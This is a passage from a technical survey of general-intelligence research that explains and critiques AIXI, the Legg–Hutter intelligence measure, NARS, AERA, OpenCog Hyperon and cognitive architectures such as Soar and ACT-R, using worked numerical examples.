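Nothing in the equation tells the agent to explore, but it explores anyway when the information is worth the cost. Take a variant of the earlier example in which the first action always pays 1, and the second pays 3 if the longer program is right and nothing if the shorter one is. On a single turn the first action is better, at 1 against 0.6. But one try of the second action reveals which program is right, and the agent can use the answer for the rest of its life. Over $m$ turns, the first action alone earns $m$, while starting with the second earns on average

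$$0.2\times 3m+0.8\,(m-1)=1.4m-0.8,$$

which is more than $m$ as soon as the agent has more than two turns left.

Hutter responds to the worry that intelligence has too many aspects by arguing that most of them follow from this one equation. Planning is built in, and the short programs that fit the agent's history serve as its knowledge. Logic has no special place in the design, but Hutter expects AIXI to learn logical reasoning if that earns reward. He regards deduction as a limiting case for situations with almost no uncertainty. He says he has proved some of these claims but that most remain to be addressed, including those about creativity and the emergence of logic.

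### The Legg–Hutter measure

If intelligence is the ability to do well in many environments, the same weighting provides a way to score any agent. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi):=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule that turns a history into a next action (or into probabilities for it). $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score $\Upsilon$ is therefore an average of the agent's expected reward across all environments in $E$, with simpler environments given more weight.

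AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise this same average. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, below even a crude program that tabulates which actions have earned reward, because it fails in every simple environment other than chess. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score, because human brains specialise in the information that human senses supply and might not do so well on an arbitrary computable problem.

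The measure has two weaknesses. The first is that nobody can compute it, because it depends on $K$. *Universal Intelligence* defends this by comparing the measure to randomness. Mathematicians define randomness as the absence of every regularity, even though tests can check for only some of them. On this view, a good definition comes first and practical tests approximate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) is a preliminary attempt at such a test.

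The other weakness, which is harder to answer, is that environments as rich as an office or a hospital contribute almost nothing to the score, because an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. Critics can say that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for a machine that has to work in this one. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that restricting the set of environments would introduce strong assumptions of its own.

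### What the approximations achieved

No computer can run AIXI itself. To add up the weights, it would have to know which programs reproduce the agent's history, and some programs run forever without producing their next output. Turing proved that no general method can identify all such programs in advance. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a computer could keep revising its estimate of the best action and would eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had done so.

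His first remedy was AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to $l$ bits long that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. It follows the program with the best provable guarantee of future reward. Hutter showed that it outperforms every other agent within those limits, but he also calls it intractable. Its own computation time per cycle is on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, far more than the $t\$ steps it allows each program. If $l$ is 100 bits, enough for about a dozen characters of text, there are about $10^{30}$ programs. A computer that could check a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

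In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues presented a version of AIXI that could be run. They replaced both computationally demanding parts of the equation. The agent considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs. It also simulates only some possible futures, from a few hundred to 25,000 per action depending on the task, and concentrates on the promising ones, a technique that had recently succeeded in computer Go. They tested the same agent on nine small tasks without giving it the rules.

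In one of the tasks, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Not counting the points lost by listening, an agent that opened a door after listening once would lose 6.5 points on average, but after two reports that agree it would gain about 6.7. The agent therefore does better if it gathers information first, and it had to discover this along with everything else about the task.

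It reached near-optimal play on eight of the tasks, at very different cost:

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The opponent in noughts and crosses moved at random. The agent matched or beat two rival learning programs on all eight tasks, though one rival could not handle noughts and crosses in a reasonable time. The ninth task was a version of Pacman in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

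This was real generality on a very small scale. Hutter saw it as an answer to the complaint that his theory was only a theory. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it act at random some of the time, because exploring the way the equation prescribes took too much computation. So the approximation gave up two of the theory's main attractions, the universal set of hypotheses and the automatic exploration.

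In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of this agent could do it. Within three years a single DeepMind algorithm had learned dozens of them. But it used a deep neural network, built no model of its environment, and owed little to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues concede that this line of work, which they call Universal AI theory, is not the main driver of modern AI.

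### How much depends on the reference machine

AIXI depends on a choice of machine $U$ on which to measure the length of programs, even though it is supposed to have no adjustable parts. The usual defence is that any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed interpreter program, so switching machines changes every length by at most a constant. This is a good defence for prediction, because the data keep arriving and eventually outweigh any constant.

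It is much weaker for an agent that chooses what data it gets. In the exploration example, suppose that on another machine the shorter program still takes 3 bits but the longer one takes 10. The odds against the longer program are now 128 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the agent will try the second action only if it has more than 64 turns left. With 50 turns left, it explores on the first machine but never on the second. It then permanently holds a false belief that trying the second action once would have corrected, because the data it collects fit both programs equally well.

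*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews general proofs, some by Hutter, that a bad choice of weights can keep AIXI from ever converging to the best behaviour. The weights depend on the reference machine, and Hutter listed how to identify a "natural" one as an open problem in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011). *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives both theories from four general principles, but still takes a reference machine as given.

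The word "optimal" therefore needs care. AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the chosen weights, but this is nearly true by definition. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is a weak requirement, because an agent can meet it by being unbeatable in one obscure environment. It would be more useful for an agent to eventually behave as well as possible in whatever environment it meets, but Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this. If value runs from 0 to 1, no such agent can guarantee that in every environment its value will eventually stay less than a quarter below the best achievable.

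Two lines of recent work repair parts of the theory. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that does not model its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fraction of the time when it acts at random. They prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable value in the long run. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards, which depend on its own behaviour. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best that could be achieved from its current situation, so an agent that has destroyed its prospects by a reckless experiment can still count as optimal.

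The other repair addresses AIXI's inability to represent a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. AIXI has this limit because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. It reasons as though it were outside the world, exchanging messages with it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others of the same kind. This matters to researchers who use AIXI-like agents to prove results about safety, because a real machine can be damaged or altered.

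Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training a very large network to predict text from the whole internet can be seen as approximating Solomonoff's universal predictor with limited resources. Planning and decision-making would then be added to this predictor, as in AIXI. They call the arguments for this view neither complete nor conclusive.

The definition of AIXI is largely finished, and it is precise enough that *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) can rewrite it in an abstract notation for comparing AGI architectures. But AIXI lacks a method that keeps the theory's generality and runs in a practical amount of time. Wang reports the standard criticism that AIXI is unrealistic for this reason. Its supporters reply that a standard can be useful even if nobody can meet it. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics,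 which does not explain how to build an engine. That is a fair defence of AIXI as theory, but it means that engineers have to get their main ideas from somewhere else.

### NARS and the logic of insufficient knowledge

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed memory and processing power, must respond in real time, and must accept new information at any moment, even if it contradicts information the system already holds. By this definition, a program that looks up answers in a complete table is not intelligent, however good its answers, and neither is AIXI, which is assumed to have unlimited computing time.

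NARS is a reasoning system for these conditions. *DriftScript* (2026), a paper on a programming language for NARS, lists the nine levels of the system's logic in order of increasing capability. The lowest levels deal with statements such as "robin → bird", which means that a robin is a kind of bird. Higher levels add compound terms, if-then statements, time, procedures and goals, and the ninth adds reasoning about the system itself.

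In ordinary logic a statement is true or false. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) describes how Wang's logic starts from such an idealised system, in which everything worth knowing is already in memory, and then reinterprets it for a system that can never be in that position. Truth becomes a matter of evidence, and the system can revise everything it believes. Each statement carries two numbers. If the system has $w$ pieces of evidence about a statement and $w^+$ of them are positive, then

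$$\text{frequency } f=\frac{w^+}{w},\qquad \text{confidence } c=\frac{w}{w+k}.$$

Frequency is the share of evidence in favour. Confidence is the amount of evidence divided by that amount plus a constant $k$, which is usually 1. Suppose the system has met ten birds and nine of them flew. The statement "bird → flyer" then has a frequency of $9/10 = 0.9$ and a confidence of $10/11 \approx 0.91$. If 900 of 1,000 birds had flown, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be about 0.999. Confidence never reaches 1, so the system can always revise a belief.

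NARS adds together two independent bodies of evidence about the same statement. If another source reports ten birds, of which five flew, the total is 14 out of 20, so the frequency falls to 0.7 while the confidence rises to about 0.95.

Deduction combines two statements that share a term. The rule multiplies the frequencies, and multiplies all four numbers to get the confidence:

$$f=f_1f_2,\qquad c=f_1f_2\,c_1c_2 .$$

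Suppose the system also believes "robin → bird" with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. From this and "bird → flyer" it derives "robin → flyer", with a frequency of $1\times 0.9=0.9$ and a confidence of $1\times 0.9\times 0.9\times 0.91\approx 0.74$. If it then learns that Tweety is a robin, again with values of 1 and 0.9, it derives that Tweety flies, with the same frequency of 0.9 but a confidence of only about 0.60. Confidence therefore falls as chains of reasoning get longer, which is sensible when every link is uncertain.

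Other rules produce guesses. If swans are birds and swans are white, NARS can infer by induction that birds are white, but one such inference counts as at most one piece of evidence, so with $k=1$ its confidence cannot exceed 0.5. *Interpretations of the Web of Data* (2009) gives an example in which the system concludes, with little confidence, that someone called Marko is a type of dog. More evidence would soon correct this conclusion, but it is valid by the standards of NARS, which require only that the system's experience support a conclusion, not that it turn out to be true.

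Despite their different methods, Hutter and Wang both hold that all knowledge of the world is tentative. Hutter blames early AI's troubles on its reliance on deductive logic, while Wang keeps logic but redefines truth within it. Both approaches also contain a constant that nobody can derive. If Wang's constant, $k$, were 10, the ten birds would give a confidence of only 0.5. But the effect of $k$ is easy to see and shrinks as evidence accumulates, whereas a poor reference machine can stop AIXI from collecting the evidence at all.

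Wang also declines to assume prior probabilities, which Solomonoff's method needs. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares NARS with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a more conventional system that uses the probability of each term, such as the share of all things that are birds. It notes that induction is difficult without these probabilities. But the two systems often produce similar results when the probabilities are very uncertain, which is the situation NARS is designed for. Their philosophical differences may therefore matter less in practice than either side's theory implies.

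### Memory and attention in NARS

A system with many beliefs could always draw more conclusions than it has time for, so NARS has to select what to reason about. It groups its knowledge by concept. The concept "bird" contains all its beliefs about birds, along with any open questions and goals that involve them. The concepts are stored in what Wang calls a bag, where every item has a priority.

In each working cycle, the system draws a concept from the bag, with high-priority concepts more likely to be drawn. From that concept it draws a task and a relevant belief, applies whatever rule fits the two, and puts everything back with adjusted priorities. A new question or an urgent goal raises the priority of the concepts it touches. Priorities decay when nothing renews them, and when a bag is full, the item with the lowest priority drops out. The system therefore forgets and may miss a conclusion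 that its beliefs support.

With this design, NARS reaches fewer conclusions when it runs short of time, but it doesn't fail, and it can report its best answer so far whenever someone asks. However, its performance depends heavily on the priorities. The logic determines which steps are legitimate, but not which of thousands of legitimate steps is worth taking next. Because NARS is supposed to be intelligent *because* its resources are short, this choice is at least as important as the logic, and there is no formula for it as clean as those for the truth values.

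### What NARS systems have done

NARS exists as working software. OpenNARS is written in Java, and a later implementation, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), is designed for efficiency and real-time use. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) describes a system that used OpenNARS to reason about visual scenes in real time, which its developers believed to be a first. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) applies NARS to traffic. The system combines the type, position, speed and direction of vehicles with background knowledge to predict risks.

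These applications show that NARS can be useful as the reasoning part of a larger system, but they don't show general intelligence. Other components turn pictures into statements before NARS can reason about them. This division of labour may be a good one, but it weakens the claim that one principle can account for perception as well as thought.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark for translating problems from ordinary language into Narsese, the formal language that NARS reads. ONA then runs the translation and returns an answer. The benchmark includes an example only if ONA answered correctly when it ran the reference translation, so ONA's success rate on those translations is 100% by construction. A score on this benchmark therefore measures how well someone translates into Narsese and cannot be used to estimate how often ONA reasons correctly.

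The lower levels of the logic are the most finished part of NARS, while its handling of goals is less settled. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (July 2026) describes a paradox in how the logic treats goals and proposes an extension to resolve it. Handling goals is basic to a system that is meant to act, yet this work came some twenty years after the first AGI book described NARS. The same NARS system has also not been shown to improve with experience on every task in a large and varied set.

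According to Wang, critics call this kind of AGI both vague and unintuitive. The goal of trying any problem is vague, but the logic's formulas are exact. Critics call the system unintuitive because it behaves unlike a person, as the deduction rule shows. If none of the ten birds had flown, most people would conclude that robins probably don't fly. The rule gives that conclusion a confidence of zero, so NARS would conclude nothing about robins unless it had the belief in a negative form. Wang's side replies that cognitive science supports the general picture of a mind that makes do with too little, and that a machine with different experience should not be expected to think like a person. The second reply is reasonable, but it rules out comparison with people, the most obvious way to judge the system, without offering another.

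### AERA and growth from a seed

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, shares Wang's premise that knowledge and resources are always limited. Kristinn Thórisson, who leads the work, and his colleagues apply this premise to cause and effect. They argue in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) that people cannot design a general intelligence by hand and can only write the seed that lets the system begin to learn, after which it has to build the rest of itself.

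A large collection of small causal models grows from the seed. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) reviews such systems and describes each model as having a left-hand pattern, a right-hand pattern, and "guard" equations that connect the values in the two. A model of a rolling ball might have "ball at position $x$ with speed $v$" on the left and "ball at position $y$ one second later" on the right, with the guard $y=x+v$.

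The system can use a model forwards to predict where the ball will be. It can also use the same model backwards from a goal, such as having the ball at a certain spot, to work out what must be true first, and that becomes a new goal. Chains of models produce plans. A failed prediction exposes a fault in a specific small model, which the system can correct or replace without relearning everything else. An executive program decides which predictions and goals deserve attention, much as priorities do in NARS.

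Thórisson and colleagues also want AERA to improve its own workings, so it represents its models and structure in a form that it can analyse and rewrite. The word "bounded" refers to limits that the designers impose on this process.

In AERA's main demonstration, an agent called S1 watched two people act out a television interview about recycling, in which they talked about objects such as cans and glass bottles and pointed at them. S1 began with a small vocabulary of concepts and the broad goals of an interviewer and an interviewee, but no grammar. By watching, it learned to use about 100 words in many kinds of sentence and to connect words such as "this" with the object someone was pointing at. It could then take part in an interview itself.

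Learning grammar, meaning and turn-taking together, by observation alone, was a notable result for a system that is not a neural network. But the demonstration covered only one topic in one format, and the designers supplied the goals that structured the conversation. In a description that Wang quotes, the project makes the much broader claim that AERA learns complex tasks in any domain and is the only system in existence that can achieve bounded recursive self-improvement. One interview is weak evidence for "any domain", and learning new models of the world is a lesser achievement than redesigning the learning process itself.

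Criticism from inside the community concerns the details of the design. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a component for Hyperon, the redesigned successor to OpenCog, in which rules predict, measure their errors and rewrite one another. It acknowledges the resemblance to AERA, but finds that AERA commits to specific ways of representing, running and learning rules that the general idea does not require and that fit poorly with Hyperon's other tools. Thórisson's group had explained its choice in 2013, arguing that a system can rewrite itself safely and usefully only if it can understand what it is rewriting, which requires one transparent format throughout. An agent that learned a second, unrelated skill from the same seed, and learned it faster because of the first, would support that position much better than the interview does.

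## Can general intelligence be assembled from known components?

OpenCog's designers combine many methods, most of them familiar from earlier AI, around one shared memory, rather than looking for a single principle. They hypothesize that the finished design would reach and surpass human-level intelligence, which is the most direct form of the claim that current methods suffice.

The project grew out of Goertzel's companies. In the late 1990s, Webmind tried to run a mind as many software agents spread over the internet, but the technology of the time was inadequate. Its successor, Novamente, organised similar processes around a central store of knowledge. In 2008 the team released much of Novamente's code as OpenCog. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) distinguish OpenCog, the software framework, from CogPrime (or OpenCogPrime), the design for a mind that the team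 has wanted to build in it.

### The parts of CogPrime

The shared memory, called the Atomspace, stores information as points and links. In an ordinary graph each link joins two points, but in the Atomspace a link can join any number of points and can also point to another link. The Atomspace can therefore represent a statement about another statement, such as "Mary believes that the crate is heavy", by linking Mary to the link between "crate" and "heavy". The designers call every point and link an atom. Facts, goals and programs are all atoms, and an atom can carry numbers, such as how probable or important it is. Any process can read and change what another process has written.

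CogPrime has about ten kinds of process. These four matter most for understanding how it is supposed to work:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw uncertain conclusions from what is in memory.
- MOSES, an evolutionary method, writes small programs. It generates many variants, scores each against a criterion, and builds new variants from what the best ones have in common.
- Economic attention allocation (ECAN) decides which atoms deserve processing time.
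- Concept formation creates atoms for new ideas, for example by blending two existing ones.

PLN treats the strength of a statement as a probability. If $s_{AB}$ is the share of As that are Bs, and $s_B$ is the share of all things that are Bs, its basic deduction rule is

$$s_{AC}=s_{AB}\,s_{BC}+(1-s_{AB})\,\frac{s_C-s_B\,s_{BC}}{1-s_B}.$$

Suppose that 80% of crates are sturdy, 90% of sturdy things can bear a dog's weight, 30% of all things are sturdy, and 40% of all things can bear the weight. The first term covers the sturdy crates and gives $0.8\times 0.9=0.72$. The fraction gives the share of flimsy things that can bear the weight, which is about 0.19. Since 20% of crates are flimsy, the second term adds about 0.04. PLN therefore gives a probability of about 0.76 that a crate will hold the dog. NARS would give 0.72, but it would need fewer numbers. PLN's answer depends on reasonable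 estimates for "all things" and on the assumption that sturdy crates behave like sturdy things in general.

Goertzel and colleagues call choosing which inference to make next the biggest challenge for Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) and for every other logical reasoning system. If 20 inferences are possible at each step, there are 3.2 million different five-step chains. Narrowing the choice to four at each step would reduce that to 1,024.

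ECAN is supposed to do the narrowing by giving each atom amounts of two artificial currencies, short-term and long-term importance. Atoms that help with the current goals receive more, and importance spreads along links to related atoms. Working memory consists of whichever atoms have short-term importance above a threshold, and is not a separate store. The designers have to tune the equations so that the system doesn't get stuck on one idea or switch between ideas too quickly.

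### One task, step by step

The OpenCog team began with simple animated characters in virtual worlds, so a virtual dog is a suitable example. The task below is invented, but each step uses a process from the CogPrime design. The dog's owner wants a ball that is on top of a wall too high for the dog to jump.

1. Perception adds atoms for the ball, the wall and a nearby crate. The owner's request becomes a goal.
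2. The goal receives short-term importance, which spreads to the ball, the wall and what the dog knows about climbing. The owner's hat stays below the threshold.
3. PLN reasons backwards. To deliver the ball the dog must hold it, to hold it the dog must get higher, and standing on the crate would probably work.
4. PLN gets stuck, because the dog has no procedure for moving a crate to a chosen place. It hands the problem to MOSES, with the crate's final distance from the wall as the score. A simulation tests candidate programs before the dog tries any of them, and PLN steers the search towards programs that resemble the dog's way of nosing a ball along.
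5. MOSES returns a program. Action selection compares the completed plan with alternatives, such as barking for help, and picks the one most likely to achieve the goal.
6. The dog gets the ball. ECAN strengthens the links between atoms that were important together, and concept formation may add an idea such as "thing to climb on", which would also cover chairs. With that concept, the next problem of this kind needs a shorter chain of inference.

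Step 4 is an example of cognitive synergy, in which processes help one another past their bottlenecks. The exchange is between knowledge of facts and knowledge of how to do things. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, 2011) discusses the same pairing for animated and robotic agents. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines the idea exactly using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. An exact definition helps, but it does not show how often one process succeeds in helping another past a bottleneck.

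### Why the team built Hyperon

By about 2020 OpenCog was hard to scale and use. Two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a deep learning library, which let them combine symbolic and neural processing. But OpenCog ran far more slowly than the neural networks, especially when they ran on graphics chips. The developers decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch, keeping the Atomspace and the theory, and named the new version Hyperon.

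The largest change is a new programming language, MeTTa. Potapov justifies it by arguing that a system cannot reason about methods written in a language such as Python, because that code is not part of the system's knowledge. A MeTTa program is itself a set of atoms, so the system can search it, reason about it and rewrite it.

MeTTa works mainly by matching patterns. Suppose the Atomspace contains the fact that Plato is human and the rule that if x is human, x is mortal. A query can search for any rule whose first half matches a stored fact. The interpreter sets x to Plato and returns the conclusion that Plato is mortal. The query is in effect a small inference method, and the designers hope that Hyperon will eventually write better ones for itself.

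Such a general language is awkward to work in. Adam Vandervorst, one of MeTTa's developers, describes a programmer who had used a comma to mean a pair of items, and whose code broke when the matching function later gave the comma a special meaning. Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should resist the temptation to create new programming languages, because so many had found after 30 years that they had worked on the language instead of on AGI. He thinks Hyperon is different because the team had already built prototypes and knew what it needed.

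In 2023 the team planned an alpha version for around the end of March 2024, with the MeTTa interpreter and a distributed Atomspace. It had already tested the distributed Atomspace on five servers with 300 million atoms and simple algorithms, and found the response times "encouraging". Separate prototypes had controlled simple agents in Minecraft and played Pong.

Goertzel (2025) presented the project as a practical path to AGI and artificial superintelligence in *OpenCog Hyperon*, a paper for the AGI-25 conference in Reykjavik. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a third-party summary, describes a newer version in which Hyperon runs an architecture called PRIMUS and can store its atoms in a purpose-built database, MORK. The summary is weak evidence, but the changes it lists are meant to fix the faults that led to the rebuild. A faster database removes an obstacle to testing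 the hypothesis, but the test itself would require a complete system to learn many different tasks, and no such system has yet appeared.

### Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R, both developed at Carnegie Mellon University, also combine several mechanisms, but far fewer than OpenCog, and each runs them in one fixed cycle. The same virtual dog illustrates the difference.

Soar stores its knowledge of how to act as if-then rules, called production rules. In each cycle, every rule whose conditions match the situation fires. Some rules propose operators, which are possible next steps, and others create preferences among them. If the preferences single out one operator, Soar applies it; otherwise, it reaches an impasse.

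Suppose the dog's rules propose both jumping and pushing the crate, and no rule prefers either. This is an impasse, so Soar sets up a subgoal of choosing between them. Inside the subgoal, it uses its rules to try each operator on an internal copy of the situation. Jumping fails and pushing the crate works, so the subgoal returns a preference for pushing the crate. In a process called chunking, Soar then traces which features of the situation the answer depended on and stores a new rule: if the target is too high to jump to and there is a crate nearby, prefer pushing the crate. The next time, the rule fires immediately and there is no impasse.

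When a process in CogPrime gets stuck, it passes its problem to a different algorithm, which needs the problem in a form it can use. Soar instead applies the same kind of rule to a smaller problem, so nothing needs translating. But a dog whose rules cannot predict what happens when it pushes a crate would be just as stuck in the subgoal. Chunking can also slow Soar down, since a learned rule with many conditions may take more time to match than it saves.

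ACT-R is a theory of human cognition as well as a program. It has separate modules for vision, movement, goals and memory for facts, and each module shows the rest of the system only what is in its buffer, which holds one item. Production rules match the contents of the buffers, and one rule fires at a time, roughly every 50 milliseconds. If several rules match, ACT-R normally picks the one with the highest utility, which it learns from reward:

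$$U_{\text{new}}=U_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(R-U_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $R$ is the reward that followed the rule's use, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate, often 0.2. At that rate, if the dog's rule for pushing crates has a utility of 2 and receives a reward of 7, its utility rises to 3.

Facts compete for retrieval by their activation. With the usual settings, the part of it that comes from past use is

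$$B=\ln\sum_j t_j^{-0.5},$$

where $t_j$ is the number of seconds since the $j$th use. A fact that the dog used 10 and 100 seconds ago has an activation of $\ln(0.316+0.1)\approx -0.88$. An hour later, without further use, it has fallen to about $-3.41$. Retrieval time is proportional to $e^{-B}$, so recalling the fact would take about 13 times as long, if ACT-R could still retrieve it at all.

Formulas like these let psychologists test ACT-R against people. According to the project's description, quoted by Wang, researchers write an ACT-R model of a task, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or controlling aircraft, and compare its results with those of people doing the same task. CogPrime does not try to match human timing or errors, so a mismatch would not count against it, but its designers also lose a way to find its mistakes. However, researchers write each ACT-R model for a particular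 task and add their own assumptions about it. Some of the generality therefore comes from the researchers, whereas the 2012 roadmap's first requirement was that a system should take on new tasks without reprogramming.

### LIDA, Sigma and the standard model of the mind

LIDA, from Franklin's group in Memphis, implements global workspace theory. In this theory, many unconscious processes compete for attention, and the winning content becomes conscious by becoming available to all of them. LIDA repeats a short cycle of perceiving, competing and acting, and slower activities such as deliberation take many cycles. In Sigma, Rosenbloom and his colleagues try to produce memory, learning, perception and decision-making from a single kind of computation on graphs, which handles symbols and probabilities together.

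Researchers behind Soar, ACT-R and Sigma have written down what the three share and proposed it as a "standard model of the mind". The main assumptions are these:

- The mind consists of a small number of modules that are independent of any task.
- A short-term working memory connects them, and there are separate long-term memories for facts and for skills.
- The mind selects one action per cycle, which in people takes about 50 milliseconds.
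- Complex behaviour arises from a sequence of such cycles, without a separate module for planning.
- Learning happens in small steps, as a side effect of doing things.

The agreement is less impressive because the three groups that reached it were not independent. Rosenbloom helped to create both Soar and Sigma, and all three architectures take the human mind as their model. The standard model also describes only what a human-like mind needs, so a system could fit it and still perform poorly at every task.

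Researchers are still extending the model, now usually called the Common Model of Cognition. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (2025) would let a system represent its own abilities and processes in working memory and reason about them with the methods it already has. If this small addition were enough for a system to think about its own thinking, that would support the claim that the main components are known.

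Goertzel and colleagues go through the standard model part by part and explain how Hyperon would supply each one. They admit that comparing the language models of the time with abilities Hyperon might have in future is unfair. But they believe that language models need radical changes to cover every part and that Hyperon's design already can.

### How many architectures aim at AGI

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that about 300 cognitive architectures exist. It covers 84 that had been implemented and, with some allowance for new projects, put to practical use. Of these, 49 were still active. Only a few explicitly pursue AGI, and the review names seven: Soar, ACT-R, NARS, LIDA, SiMA, Sigma and CogPrime.

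The others mostly have narrower aims. Some model a single aspect of the mind, such as attention or emotion. ARDIS inspects surfaces for visual defects, and MusiCog interprets and composes music. Kotseruba and Tsotsos gathered information on more than 900 practical projects. These architectures are clearly useful, but the projects are weak evidence of generality because most are separate programs written for a particular purpose.

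The review also notes that an architecture's abilities are hard to judge from the agents built with it. An architecture is a framework, and each agent shows only some of the abilities claimed for it in theory. Some agents also have abilities that the architecture lacks. For example, Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system, while Soar itself has no real perception for physical sensors. Publications often do not make clear which abilities belong to the architecture, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos credit it with everything its agents have demonstrated. Readers of the resulting list may imagine a single system with all of these abilities, but nobody has built one.

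### Do the parts gain from combination?

Combining methods should bring some gain because one may succeed where another fails. Suppose a task has five steps, and each of two methods completes any given step half the time. Either method alone completes the task about 3% of the time. If their failures are independent and the system can switch whenever one method is stuck, it completes each step 75% of the time and the whole task about 24% of the time. If both methods fail on the same steps, there is no gain. The calculation also assumes that switching takes no extra time or resources and that the system can detect when a method is stuck.

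Combining components has clearly worked elsewhere in AI. DeepMind's Go programs played much better with a neural network guiding a search than with the network alone. Researchers could show this by turning off the search and measuring how much worse the programs played.

CogPrime's designers have described their claims in enough detail for tests of that kind. Their two-volume 2014 book, *Engineering General Intelligence*, includes tables of how each of eight processes might help each of the others. Of the 56 possible kinds of help, the tables describe a benefit for 46 and list the other ten as having no significant direct synergy. According to one entry, for instance, importance values let PLN prune its inference trees. An experimenter could test this by running PLN on the same problems with and without those values and counting how many it solved. The tables describe mechanisms but include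 no measurements, and Goertzel and colleagues write only that they suspect these synergies are critical for advanced AGI.

Defenders can reply that synergy may appear only when most of the parts are in place, so early tests would make the design look worse than it is. This is possible, but it fits badly with the tables, which describe pairs of processes helping each other. If the pairs do help each other, two working processes are enough to test for synergy.

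### What integration costs

If eight processes each communicated directly with the other seven, programmers would have to write 56 translations. With the Atomspace, each process needs only one, to and from the common format. That is a strong argument for a shared memory, but every process then has to use a format that may not suit it.

Goertzel and colleagues describe difficulties in combining components throughout their account. The Torch experiment was slow because the symbolic side could not keep up. No existing database offered every kind of index that the Atomspace needs, so the team used two different databases and added a layer of software to direct each request to the right one. Standard caching methods also worked badly because they rely on patterns of use that the Atomspace does not follow. Such problems have to be solved before anyone can find out whether the design works, though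 solving them is not a discovery about intelligence.

Potapov names two larger challenges for Hyperon. Its store of explicit knowledge has to grow to at least the amount of information that language models absorb, and it must avoid the brittleness of earlier symbolic systems, which often failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen. Brittleness is the more worrying challenge for the claim that current methods suffice. More machines would help expand the store of knowledge, but brittleness was a problem in symbolic AI for decades, and nobody can assume that a known method fixes it.

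### Missed milestones and money

Twelve years into OpenCog, its developers began to consider starting again, and they had still not fully implemented the system that their hypothesis requires. They say this was partly because computers and data were too limited for rapid experiments for much of the project's history. They also say that the software was never easy to use, that it had no simple, exciting demonstrations for newcomers to build on, and that AGI was unpopular. Goertzel writes that the project "pretty much failed" to attract the large community of volunteers that its name was meant to suggest. A small group did most of the work on Hyperon, and Goertzel and colleagues admit that this group was somewhat insular.

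The other explanation is a lack of money. Goertzel jokes that he had the main ideas for a decentralised computing network in the 1990s, and that Hyperon would be far better funded if he had thought of using the network for a currency. The team has since tied the project to several companies, including one that sells AI to businesses and another that studies unusually long-lived flies. Robert Werko, an executive at one of them, concedes that commercial work can distract from research.

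Lack of funds plausibly explains why nobody finished the design, but it gives no reason to think the finished design would succeed. Soar and ACT-R had decades of research funding, much of it from the American military, and neither reached human-level AI. Deep learning also started cheaply. In 2012, a university team used two graphics cards to train the network that transformed image recognition, and the large investments followed that result. OpenCog's supporters can answer that one network can show early success on one benchmark, while an integrated mind takes years to assemble. This disadvantage makes small demonstrations of synergy more valuable to the project, since they are the least expensive evidence it could offer investors.

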